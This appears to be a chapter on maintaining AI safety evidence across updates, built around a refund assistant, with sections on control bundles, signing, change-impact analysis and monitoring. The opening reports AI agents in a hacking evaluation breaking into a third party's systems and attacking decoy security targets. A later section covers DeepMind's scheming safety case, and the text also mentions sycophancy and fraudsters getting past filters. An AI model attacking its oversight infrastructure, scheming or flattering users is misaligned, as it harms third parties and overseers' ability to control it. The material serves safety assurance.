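Sometimes the rule stays the same but people discover a risk nobody had tested for. OpenAI built a new test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into a third party's systems. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks surrounded by decoy targets, to see whether they would attack the security infrastructure around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to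 reach them.

OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards and says the figures do not describe normal use. Based on later testing, it also believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. Even so, a high score for refusing harmful requests would have provided little assurance here, because it measures how a model responds to malicious people, and no one had asked these models to attack the decoys.

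The shop might similarly learn that stalkers are using the assistant's order lookup to find out where other customers live. The March result of 0.6% would still be correct, but that test counts only fraudulent refunds, so rerunning it every night would not detect leaked addresses.

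## Versioned control bundles: recording what runs, what protects it and what was tested

In September the shop has a test result from 3 March and an assistant that may have changed since. To decide whether the result still applies, the shop has to know exactly what it tested. A versioned control bundle is a single record, with its own identifier, that links a configuration to its safety controls, the evidence about them and the approval to deploy. The term describes a practice that has no agreed standard.

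Some standards and proposals cover parts of a control bundle. SPDX 3.0, a standard format for listing the parts of a piece of software, covers AI models and datasets, although *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few practical tools can produce such lists automatically. A list of parts shows which model the assistant uses, but not whether it may pay refunds. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) therefore adds fields for what an AI agent may do, including its tools, permissions, memory and approval steps. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) adds expiry dates for evidence and a named person who authorises deployment. Its worked example is a refund agent. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

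### A bundle for the support assistant

The shop's bundle might look like this:

| Field | Entry in version 12 |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's name for the model, with its dated version |
| System prompt | Version 31, with its hash |
| Input filter | Version 4.2, blocks messages that score above 0.80 |
| Permissions | Read orders; refund up to $500, enforced by the payment server |
| Human approval | Refunds of more than $50 and up to $500 |
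| Monitor | Hourly refund count, alert at twice the usual number |
| Data sources | Order database; help page as of 1 March |
| Policy version | Refund policy of 1 February, 60-day refund period |
| Test results | 3 March, 1,000 scripted fraudulent requests: filter blocked 900, model refused 90, employee rejected 4, shop paid 6 |
| Known gaps | English only; attackers did not adapt; no test with the filter off |
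| Approver | Finance director, 5 March |
| Expiry date | 3 September |
| Withdraw if | The server pays any refund above $500, or hourly refunds exceed $5,000 |

The prompt appears as a hash, a kind of fingerprint, so an outsider can check it without reading it. Dutta and Moharir also let companies mark a field "unknown", because they expect few companies would adopt a format that requires full disclosure.

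Under Srivastava's rules, an approval expires no later than any result it depends on, and an expired approval counts as no approval. A change to the assistant can also make a result unusable before it expires, depending on which parts the result relied on.

Another of these rules requires the shop to set its limit before the test and to call the claim supported only if the upper end of the statistical uncertainty is within that limit. The March result of six payments in 1,000 requests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 1.2%. The claim that fewer than 1% of fraudulent requests succeed would therefore be "unresolved", although four payments would have been few enough to support it. The shop could still deploy, since losing a few hundred dollars is not a severe harm, but it should list this doubt among the known gaps.

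Comparing two versions of a structured record is easy. Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their comparison program correctly identified the type of every change. But they made the changes in the records, so the program only had to compare two files. If someone raises the shop's approval threshold without updating the record, the comparison won't detect the change.

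### Hashes, signatures and build records

Cryptographic hashes tie the record to the actual files. A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the shop recorded its prompt's hash in March, it can compute the hash again in September and compare the two to check whether the prompt has changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the change matters, because correcting a comma alters the hash as much as adding an instruction to approve every refund.

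Anyone who can alter the prompt may be able to alter the recorded hash too, so the shop signs the record. It signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing AI models. The signer lists every file, such as the weights, configuration and datasets, with its hash, then signs the whole list once. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. A valid signature is evidence of where a model came from, but a company can also sign a dangerous model.

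Companies can sign claims about files as well. The open-source project in-toto provides a way to record how people produce software. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement that identifies a file by its hash and attaches a claim of a stated type. A test laboratory could sign a statement that a filter blocked 900 of 1,000 requests on 3 March. If the shop then installed a different filter, the hashes wouldn't match, so anyone who checked them would see that the result wasn't for the new filter.

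Build records trace a file back to its source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework, grades them by how hard they are to forge. At level 1 of the Build track, the build system records who built the software, how, and from what source, but forging this record is trivial. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the code being built, so forging the record would require exploiting a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit.

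Signing prompts would probably have helped with only one of Grok's two failures in 2025. In May an employee changed the prompt without review. A server that loads only signed prompts would have rejected the change, unless the employee could also sign it. In July an outdated instruction got into the prompt by mistake. If xAI had signed that prompt, it would have passed every check.

### Policies as code and OSCAL

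Some of the shop's refund policy is for people to read, but engineers can write the parts that a computer enforces as code, with version numbers and tests. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an example that permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is less than $500. AWS also gives a test for a refund policy, a request for $750 that the system should deny. The shop should also test a request for exactly $500, because the AWS rule would block it but the shop's server rejects only refunds above $500. A programmer writing the rule has to choose whether to allow exactly $500, a detail two people can miss when they agree on "a $500 limit".

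AWS checks tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's own code. The gateway blocks any call that no policy permits, but only if the call goes through the gateway. If a developer gives the assistant a second, direct connection to the payment server, the $500 rule is still in the bundle but doesn't limit payments made through that connection.

Users of Open Policy Agent, another tool for such rules, can package and sign the rules as a file called a "bundle". Here, a bundle also includes the model, the evidence and the approval.

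NIST has developed machine-readable formats for much of the remaining record. They are called OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. NIST's *Layers and Models* explains how they build on each other. For the shop, they might work like this:

- A catalogue defines a control, such as a limit on the size of refunds.
- A profile selects the controls that apply and sets their values, such as $500.
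- A component definition describes how one part, such as the payment server, can provide a control.
- A system security plan describes how the shop's whole system implements the selected controls.
- An assessment plan and its results cover what the shop tested, when, and what it found.
- A plan of action lists open problems, such as the lack of tests in Polish.

The files refer to each other, so an auditor can trace a failed test back to the original requirement. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* (OSCAL) says that software can use these links to detect a change and start a new assessment, and that automation can shorten audits from months to minutes. The time saved is mostly in paperwork, since someone still has to send the fraudulent requests used in testing. NIST supports both continuous and "snapshot in time" assessments, so OSCAL doesn't settle how often to test.

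A company can write its own OSCAL catalogue, but NIST has not finished adapting its security controls to AI. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order in September 2026 required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its latest listed document is an outline from January 2026, which covers predictive AI rather than assistants like the shop's.

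### Experiments with automatic release checks

Once the policy and the evidence are machine-readable, software can compare them before every release. Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) built a gate that does this in *Audit-as-code*, and it returns "pass", "warn" or "block". The policy sets minimum scores for traceability (whether someone can reconstruct how the system produced an output) and for explainability, with higher minimums for riskier systems. Some problems, including serious leaks of personal data, block a release regardless of the scores.

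Of 1,000 invented scenarios run through the gate, 409 passed. Missing evidence was the most common problem, affecting 267 scenarios. Three of five real models also passed. A toxic-comment classifier failed because it treated groups too unequally, and Meta's Llama-3 failed because it leaked personal data. Both passed after repairs. Checking all 1,000 scenarios took 4.5 seconds, so almost all the effort of using such a gate goes into producing the evidence.

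Muhammad and colleagues report that their gate was 100% accurate, but they used its own decisions as the correct answers. The results for simpler methods are more informative. Checking only whether the required documents existed would have let through about 40% of the cases that broke the gate's safety rules.

The framework also calculates a "readiness" score by multiplying the lower of the traceability and explainability scores by the system's risk, so a riskier system with the same evidence gets a higher score. The two real models that failed had readiness scores of 0.73 and 0.74, while the three that passed had scores of 0.61 to 0.65. However, a high readiness score can't override a block.

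Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) tries to derive claims about a whole system from claims about its parts. Each claim includes the hash of the file it concerns, a measured value and the conditions of the test. In the paper's single case study, a chatbot developer combines 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software then records 92% accuracy for the combined set without a new test.

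That arithmetic works for documents but can go badly wrong for safety controls, because two controls may fail on the same requests. Suppose the shop had tested its filter and its model separately, and each had missed 10% of fraudulent requests. If the failures were independent, 1% would get past both (10% × 10%). Without evidence of independence, the bounds that Srivastava recommends run from 0% to 10%. The shop avoided this problem in March by sending every request through the whole arrangement.

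### One release, from proposal to rollback

Suppose the supplier offers a new model that handles complaints better but refuses only half of the fraudulent requests that reach it. The shop decides to use it with a stricter filter. A developer copies version 12 of the bundle, changes the model and the filter threshold, and submits the result as version 13.

Release software checks the hashes and signatures and confirms that the payment server rejects a $750 refund. It then sends the 1,000 fraudulent requests through a private copy of the system, with an employee handling approvals as usual. The stricter filter blocks 990. Of the other ten, the model refuses five, the employee rejects two, and three get through, which is few enough to meet even Srivastava's rule. The software also has to send honest requests, since the stricter filter may block customers who are owed money.

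The finance director reviews the new results and the differences between the two versions, then signs. She needs to see the results for each control as well as the total, because fraud has fallen from 0.6% to 0.3% but the shop now depends much more on its filter.

For the first week, only 5% of customers get version 13. This may reveal crashes and complaints, but the shop will learn little about fraud. If the shop normally receives 400 refund requests a day, version 13 will handle 140 that week, of which perhaps two are fraudulent. Srivastava calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The evidence about fraud therefore has to come mainly from deliberate tests.

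Nothing alarming happens, and the shop switches everyone to version 13. A few days later, honest customers complain that the filter is blocking them, so an engineer restores the filter's old threshold but keeps the new model. The new model refuses only half of the fraudulent requests that pass the filter at that threshold, so 3% of all fraudulent requests end in a payment, as in the fine-tuning example.

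The old filter was good enough for the old model, and the new filter for the new model, but nobody had tested the old filter with the new model. To return to a configuration it has evidence for, the shop has to restore all of version 12, including the model, filter, prompt and permissions.

In Zhao's case study, the release software automatically restores the previous version of the whole system after a monitor finds factual errors in 5% of the chatbot's answers, above the 4% limit. But Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had started asking about topics the knowledge base covered poorly. The previous version would probably do no better on those questions.

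Rolling back won't recover money the shop has already paid to fraudsters, and it may not be possible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. The approval for version 12 also expires after 3 September. The shop should either keep testing its fallback or have a simpler one, such as turning off the refund tool and sending every request to staff.

### Checking what is actually running

Anyone outside the shop still has to take its word that the approved version is the one on the server. An auditor with access can compute the hashes there, but this covers only the moment of the visit. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use secure hardware to let users check each reply remotely, without seeing the developer's private prompt. The method has four steps:

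1. The developer loads a public program, which includes the filter, into a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. The hardware records the program's hash.
2. The developer loads the private agent, including its prompt. The public program controls everything that goes in or out.
3. When the agent replies, the secure environment signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply. This document is called an attestation.
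4. The user computes the expected hashes from the public code, the message and the reply, compares them with those in the document, and checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating by altering the filter's code in ten trials, the attestation in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification caught every case. Filtering and replying took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and the secure server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

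The user still has to trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. The models ran outside the secure area, and the program reached them over the internet. They included Llama Guard 3, which judged whether messages were safe. The attestation was therefore good evidence that the program had consulted the filter service, but not of which weights that service was running. A flaw in the public program could also let the private agent bypass the filter.

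### Hidden updates, live data and personal settings

The shop can't compute the hash of a model it rents, because it never receives the weights. The model's name isn't enough to identify the version. OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025 without changing its name, so a bundle that listed only "GPT-4o" would still have looked up to date. For rented models, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate from the provider that ties the model's name to a specific version of the service. The shop then depends on the provider to issue the certificate honestly. It could also send the model the same questions every day and watch for a shift in the answers, although it might not be able to tell small changes from the model's normal variation.

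The order database is live data that changes with every sale, so any hash of it would be out of date within minutes. Instead, the shop can record which tables the assistant may read and what must be true of them, for example that every refunded order has a refund mark. A nightly check of that rule would catch the missing marks that let a customer claim the same $40 twice. A company whose assistant searches the web can't set such rules for other people's pages. For example, a record of every file behind xAI's Grok 4 would not have included the online joke about its surname.

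Per-user settings multiply the number of configurations. The AWS rule that permits refunds only for John is one policy, but it gives him powers that other users don't have. Ten independent on/off settings would produce 1,024 configurations, and the shop can't run 1,000 requests through each. The shop could instead record how the system assigns settings, test the combinations that give the assistant the most power, and log which settings applied to each conversation.

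Even if the shop could prove that the right filter ran on every message, the filter might still have made the wrong decision. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Users need the filter's code to verify the attestation, so a dishonest developer can study the code and practise getting past the filter. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

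The same gap exists for human approval. The approval log records the name of the shop's employee, the time and her decision. If she approves 200 refunds in an hour, the log will be complete even though she spent an average of only 18 seconds on each. Srivastava would credit the shop for her reviews only after someone had measured how many planted errors she catches at a normal workload.

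## Deciding which evidence survives a change

The shop could rerun all its tests after every change, but that is slow and expensive, particularly because an employee has to handle the approvals each time. It could also assume that its old results still hold, which is how it came to run an old filter with a new model when nobody had tested the two together. Change-impact analysis is a way to decide whether to reuse each piece of evidence or retest. The shop links each safety claim to its evidence, and each piece of evidence to the parts of the system it depends on. When a part changes, the shop follows the links to see which claims may have lost their support.

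### Kelly and McDermid's method

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* sets out a method for deciding which evidence in a safety case survives a change. Kelly and McDermid, of the University of York, presented the method at a conference in 1999 and published a journal article on it in 2001. They identified the problem partly through discussions with engineers at Rolls-Royce, which funded the work. Safety cases were large, poorly structured texts in which one change could affect many other passages, and their writers often left out their assumptions.

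Their remedy was to draw the case as a diagram. The main safety claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and the evidence is at the bottom. Beside the claims are the assumptions and operating conditions under which they hold. The method then has five steps:

1. Notice a challenge to the case, such as a new regulation, a design change, or operating data that contradict an estimate.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or assumption that it affects, and cross it out on the diagram.
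3. Follow the links to see what else it might damage. Bad evidence weakens the claims above it, and a bad assumption weakens every claim that relies on it.
4. Choose a repair, which might be new evidence, a design change, a weaker claim or narrower operating conditions.
5. Rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

A repair can damage another part of the case, so engineers may have to go round more than once.

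The first step is harder than it looks because a safety case's assumptions can fail even when the equipment has not changed. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns British train drivers of danger. The safety case assumed that drivers would respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds more often than necessary, they may get used to cancelling it without thinking.

The worked example is a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. An analysis of the code puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and tests also support the five-second claim. Engineers then find a fault in the analysis tool and discard its result. The tests still support the claim, with some time to spare, so the engineers could leave the repair until a later batch of changes, although the argument would be weaker in the meantime. If the corrected tool gives 2.9 seconds,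 they update that figure but don't need to change the five-second claim. Safety margins and independent kinds of evidence both make a case easier to maintain.

The diagram shows only what a change might have damaged, so an engineer has to decide what was actually damaged. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for every "no impact" decision. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, found 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020, most of which flag more of the case than a change affects. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an approach that sorts the parts of a case into those to revise, recheck or reuse. Flagging too much is safer than flagging too little, but if every edit to the shop's prompt flagged every test, the staff would soon stop paying attention to the flags, as the train drivers do with the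 buzzer.

Industry still did most of this work by hand, according to Cârlan and colleagues. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company that makes industrial control systems with more than a million lines of code. Its engineers must analyse every code change before making it, and their reports become a crucial part of the safety case that an outside assessor examines.

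### Replacing the support assistant's model

Suppose the supplier replaces the model and the shop keeps everything else in version 12. Tracing the change through the shop's evidence might give this result:

| Evidence from March | Depends on | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Payment server rejected a $750 refund sent straight to it | Server code and settings | Keep |
| Filter blocked 900 of 1,000 fraudulent requests | Filter, threshold, wording of the requests | Keep for those requests; retest on full conversations |
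| Model refused 90 of the other 100 | Model, prompt, and the filter, which determined the 100 | Retest |
| Employee rejected four refunds | Employee, workload, what the model writes about each refund | Retest |
| Shop paid six refunds | Everything above | Retest |

The shop has to measure the filter's miss rate again with the new model behind it. The filter reads each message before the model does, so it would block the same 900 scripted requests again. But real customers reply to what the assistant tells them, so their messages will change with the model. A more capable model may also act on coded messages that the old one couldn't decode.

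The employee hasn't changed either, but her job may now be harder. If the new model refuses only half of the fraudulent requests that reach it, she has about 20 to catch instead of four. The new model may also describe a false claim more convincingly.

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's output if the model has changed materially. The paper recommends basing the amount of retesting on the stakes, how much the evaluators know about the change, and how broad the claim is. If models change too fast for retesting to keep up, the proposed use may be impractical, but the speed of change does not justify applying old results to a new model.

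In Srivastava's refund example, by contrast, a major model change invalidates even the evidence for a server-side refund limit, because his list of dependencies marks the model as critical to that evidence. Either answer can be right, depending on how the shop ran the test. The model plays no part if a tester sends large refunds straight to the payment server, but if the tester tricks the assistant into requesting them, the result depends partly on which requests that model made. Evidence from testing a control directly therefore lasts longer, although the shop still needs the full test to find failures that involve several controls.

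*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea for AI systems that carry out statistical analyses. The developer limits the AI to certain analyses and validates a rule that controls false positives whichever of them the AI uses. The developer then needs no further evidence to replace the model or edit its prompt, as long as the permitted analyses stay the same. Adding a check that can only veto results doesn't require new evidence either. Similarly, a second filter at the shop could only block refunds, so it couldn't directly increase fraud, but fraud might still rise if the employee relied on the filter and became less careful.

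The evidence for the refund limit survives the new model, but it never covered small frauds like the six that succeeded in March.

### Recent proposals for AI systems

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an argument that a company can reuse for every update. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, the company shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that its monitoring figures are within limits set in advance. It also records who approved the new safety case. This is a good list of what to show, but a company still has to work out which tests to rerun. The paper's case study of an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts uses a different argument, so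 it doesn't test this one.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) focuses on planning the retests. Monitoring can reopen a claim, for example if confidence in it falls below 95%. After an update, engineers sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They decide what to do first based on each claim's importance for safety and the estimated resources needed to replace its evidence.

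Estimates of how long each test takes would help the shop plan, since rerunning the scripted requests through the filter takes minutes and testing the employee takes hours. But the shop might then keep postponing the employee's test, which may matter more. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of the system used during design, which they demonstrated on a scenario with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. They have described the process for handling later changes but have not built it.

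Srivastava's rules are the most specific. As well as any expiry date, each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how important the component is to the evidence:

| Size of the change | If the component is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
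| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

Evidence marked "review" needs a person to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a set deadline, but the shop can't use it to justify giving the assistant more power. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported is unresolved again. A record that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a company gains nothing by leaving the list empty.

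Someone still has to judge the size of each change, and for a rented model the shop would probably rely on its supplier to do so. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o kept the old name and could easily have been classed as a patch, but it made the model noticeably sycophantic. The shop would do better to treat any change to the model as major until its own tests suggest otherwise. Srivastava describes his table as a set of illustrative defaults, and one hypothesis he wants others to test is that teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost.

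All three proposals rely on people knowing what depends on what. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) warn that it may be hard to trace changes in machine-learning components back to requirements. An engineer can find the line of code that enforces the $500 limit, but not the part of a retrained model that makes it refuse a liar. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more testing and a gradual release. They add that refusing an update can be riskier than accepting it, for example if the current version has a critical flaw.

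### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for the internal use of its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet both conditions.

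Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report several gaps that would make it hard to maintain:

- Google DeepMind said that the case covered "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable.
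- It did not explain what would happen when the model was updated.
- It did not define whether the assured system included tools, long-term memory and other supporting software.
- It set no events that would trigger a new evaluation, and no process for using operating data to revise the case.

If a safety case doesn't define the system it covers, nobody can tell which parts of its argument a change affects. For instance, if Google DeepMind gave the model long-term memory, a reader couldn't tell whether the old evidence still applied.

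The four-month limit also offers less protection than it seems to, because a date alone doesn't account for the next model improving faster than expected. Unlike reactor operators, who don't try to slow down the shutdown system after approval, AI developers work hard to make their models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers want this. Both abilities could also help a model to scheme. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

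The case also had weaknesses that better rules for updates would not have fixed. The reviewers thought that even before any update, the tests gave only weak support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use. They also rejected the assumption that severe harm requires great stealth. No stealth was needed in 2012, when a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million.

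Some of this criticism may be harsh if the case was a research exercise. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for deployment decisions, though they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. They praised the company for publishing it and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Their review also shows how hard it is to keep up. If reviewers had started on the day of publication and worked at the same pace, they would have finished with one of the four months left.

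### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the shop runs *n* tests on its assistant and none of them ends in a fraudulent payment. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

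The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean tests, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%; after 300, about 1%; and after 3,000, about 0.1%. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the system will get in use. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick are closer to one test than to 300. Fraudsters also look for the attack that works best, which may succeed often even if typical attacks all failed in testing.

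To apply the result to a new version, the shop has to assume that the new version fails no more often than the old one. It can justify this if the change doesn't affect anything the result depends on, as with the refund limit and the new model. Or it might be able to show that the change adds at most, say, half a percentage point to the failure rate, which would raise the limit on the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. Either way, the shop has to rely on what it knows about the change, because the old tests contain no information about it.

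A few tests of the new version can't replace that knowledge. Suppose the shop has 300 clean tests of the old version and 30 of the new one. Combining them gives 330 tests and a limit of 0.9%, but that limit is valid only if both versions fail equally often, which is what the shop is trying to find out. The 30 new tests alone give a limit of nearly 10%. A version that failed 5% of the time would still have a 21% chance of passing all 30.

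The shop learns more by sending the same requests through both versions and comparing the results one by one. If each version wrongly pays six refunds in 1,000 requests, the total is unchanged, but the new version may have fixed all six old failures and introduced six others. The shop also needs some requests that its engineers haven't seen, because once they have adjusted the filter to stop the six frauds from March, stopping those six again is weak evidence that it will stop others. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* lists rotating sets of held-back tests among the ways to reduce the cost of retesting.

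### Minor changes that add up

Companies often compare a new version with the one just before it. Suppose each update to the shop's assistant raises the true rate of successful fraud by 0.1 percentage points. In a test with 1,000 requests, that is about one more fraudulent payment, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Each version would look about as good as the last, but after ten updates the rate would have risen from 0.6% to 1.6%.

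Comparing results with a fixed baseline makes the trend visible, because a rise from the original six payments to sixteen is much harder to attribute to chance than a rise from six to seven. The fixed limit of 1% would also help if the shop runs the full test often enough to notice when it has passed the limit.

The comparison in Lee and colleagues' argument for updates is also weak because a new version passes if it shows no statistically significant deterioration. With 1,000 requests per version, fraudulent payments could rise from six to 14 without the difference being significant at the usual 5% level, and a smaller test would be even easier to pass. Their limits on monitoring figures might catch the problem, but only if the shop could measure fraud in live use. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a better standard, in which the company has to show with stated confidence that the new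 system is worse by no more than a set margin, which it cannot do if the test is too small.

Small changes can also combine in ways that no single review would reveal. Suppose the shop's approval software adds up all refunds on an order before it applies the $50 threshold. An engineer simplifies the software to check each refund separately. A retest shows no difference, because the assistant never makes more than one refund per order. Two months later, someone edits the prompt to let the assistant refund items separately. A fraudster can now get $200 back on one order as four $50 refunds without any employee seeing them.

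Under Srivastava's table, that edit to the prompt would probably count as a patch and trigger a review only of evidence for which the prompt was critical. The shop might not have listed the prompt under its approval tests. Srivastava acknowledges that his rules don't account for many small changes adding up, and tells companies to set their own limit. The shop could, for example, run the full test after every tenth patch or every three months, whichever comes first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the whole system when its core behaviour or physical powers change. By that standard, the shop should have treated separate refunds as more than a change of wording.

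A baseline from March includes only attacks from March, so if the shop can still run version 12, it should send current attacks through both that version and the latest one. If both do worse than in March, the fraudsters have probably improved. If only the latest version does worse, the shop's own changes are the more likely cause. Once a new version has passed the full test, the shop can use it as the next baseline, but it should keep the 1% limit fixed so that the standard doesn't change with the system.

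## Monitoring controls in operation: measures, thresholds and detection delay

Rules for retesting after a change only help if the shop knows that something has changed. Fraudsters change their wording without warning, and a supplier may update a model without renaming it, so the shop has to measure its controls while customers are using them. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for more guidance on how to do this. Factories, banks and makers of self-driving cars have worked on this problem for longer, and the shop can borrow most of its methods from them.

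### What the shop can measure

| Measure | At the shop | What a rise might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Share of messages that the filter blocks | More fraud, or a filter that blocks more honest customers |
| Misses on seeded tests | Planted frauds that get past a control | A weaker control, or harder tests |
| False alarms | Honest messages among a sample of blocked ones | A filter that is too strict, or new kinds of honest message |
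| Overrides | Blocked refunds that staff decide to pay anyway | A filter that is too strict, or staff who approve without reading |
| Outages | Minutes in which the filter doesn't respond | Messages that reach the model unchecked, or customers who get no answer |
| Incidents | Fraudulent refunds that the shop later confirms | A failed control, better attackers, or better detective work |

The block rate is the easiest of these measures to collect but one of the hardest to interpret. If 1% of the shop's messages are fraudulent, and the filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the honest ones, it blocks 2.9% of all messages, and more than two thirds of the blocked messages are honest. If the filter deteriorates until it catches only half of the fraud, the block rate falls to 2.5%, a drop that a busy weekend could hide. If it also starts to block 2.4% of honest messages, the rate returns to 2.9%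 and the chart looks normal.

Seeded tests measure misses directly, because the shop knows the right answer in advance. A tester mixes known frauds in with the real requests and records which controls stop them. The payment server keeps a private list of these requests so that it can cancel any refund that gets through, but the filter, the model and the employee shouldn't be able to recognise them. For human reviewers, Srivastava would also count the honest requests they reject and measure how quickly they pass on a problem. He gives no credit for a reviewer who can't block or reverse the action.

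### Safety performance indicators

A measurement is more useful for safety if someone has decided in advance which value would be unacceptable and which claim that value would undermine. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator (SPI). Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to its passengers, but it is an SPI only if the safety case depends on it.

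Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators should warn of it beforehand. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. One of the shop's claims is that fewer than 1% of fraudulent requests end in a payment. Confirmed fraudulent refunds are a lagging indicator for this claim, and how often the payment server rejects a refund above $500 is a leading one. Each rejection means that the limit worked, but also that the assistant attempted a payment it should never have made.

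A single incident doesn't necessarily falsify a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. An incident of that type may be the one allowed, so the operator has to look at the history of the whole fleet. Likewise, one fraudulent $40 refund is compatible with the shop's 1% limit. But a single $600 refund would falsify the claim that the server rejects everything above $500.

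The reverse problem, which is harder to notice, is that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, as Ratiu and colleagues point out. This could happen with fraud, since the shop can count only the frauds that somebody discovers. Ratiu and colleagues propose a second set of indicators to check the first. For example, a loss that none of the lower-level indicators warned about would trigger an alarm about the monitoring. They describe this as initial work, and the alarm in this example comes only after the loss.

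### The population stability index

The shop may not learn for weeks whether a refund was fraudulent, but it can see immediately whether its messages have changed. Banks have a similar problem with loans, because borrowers can take years to default. They commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace back to 1994 in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. It sorts the inputs into bins and compares the share in each bin with the share expected from an earlier period:

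PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is the expected share of a bin, *a* is the actual share, and the sum runs over all bins. The shop could sort messages by the fraud score that its filter gives them, with March as the baseline:

| Fraud score | *e* (March) | *a* (September) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.405 | 0.081 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
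| High | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |

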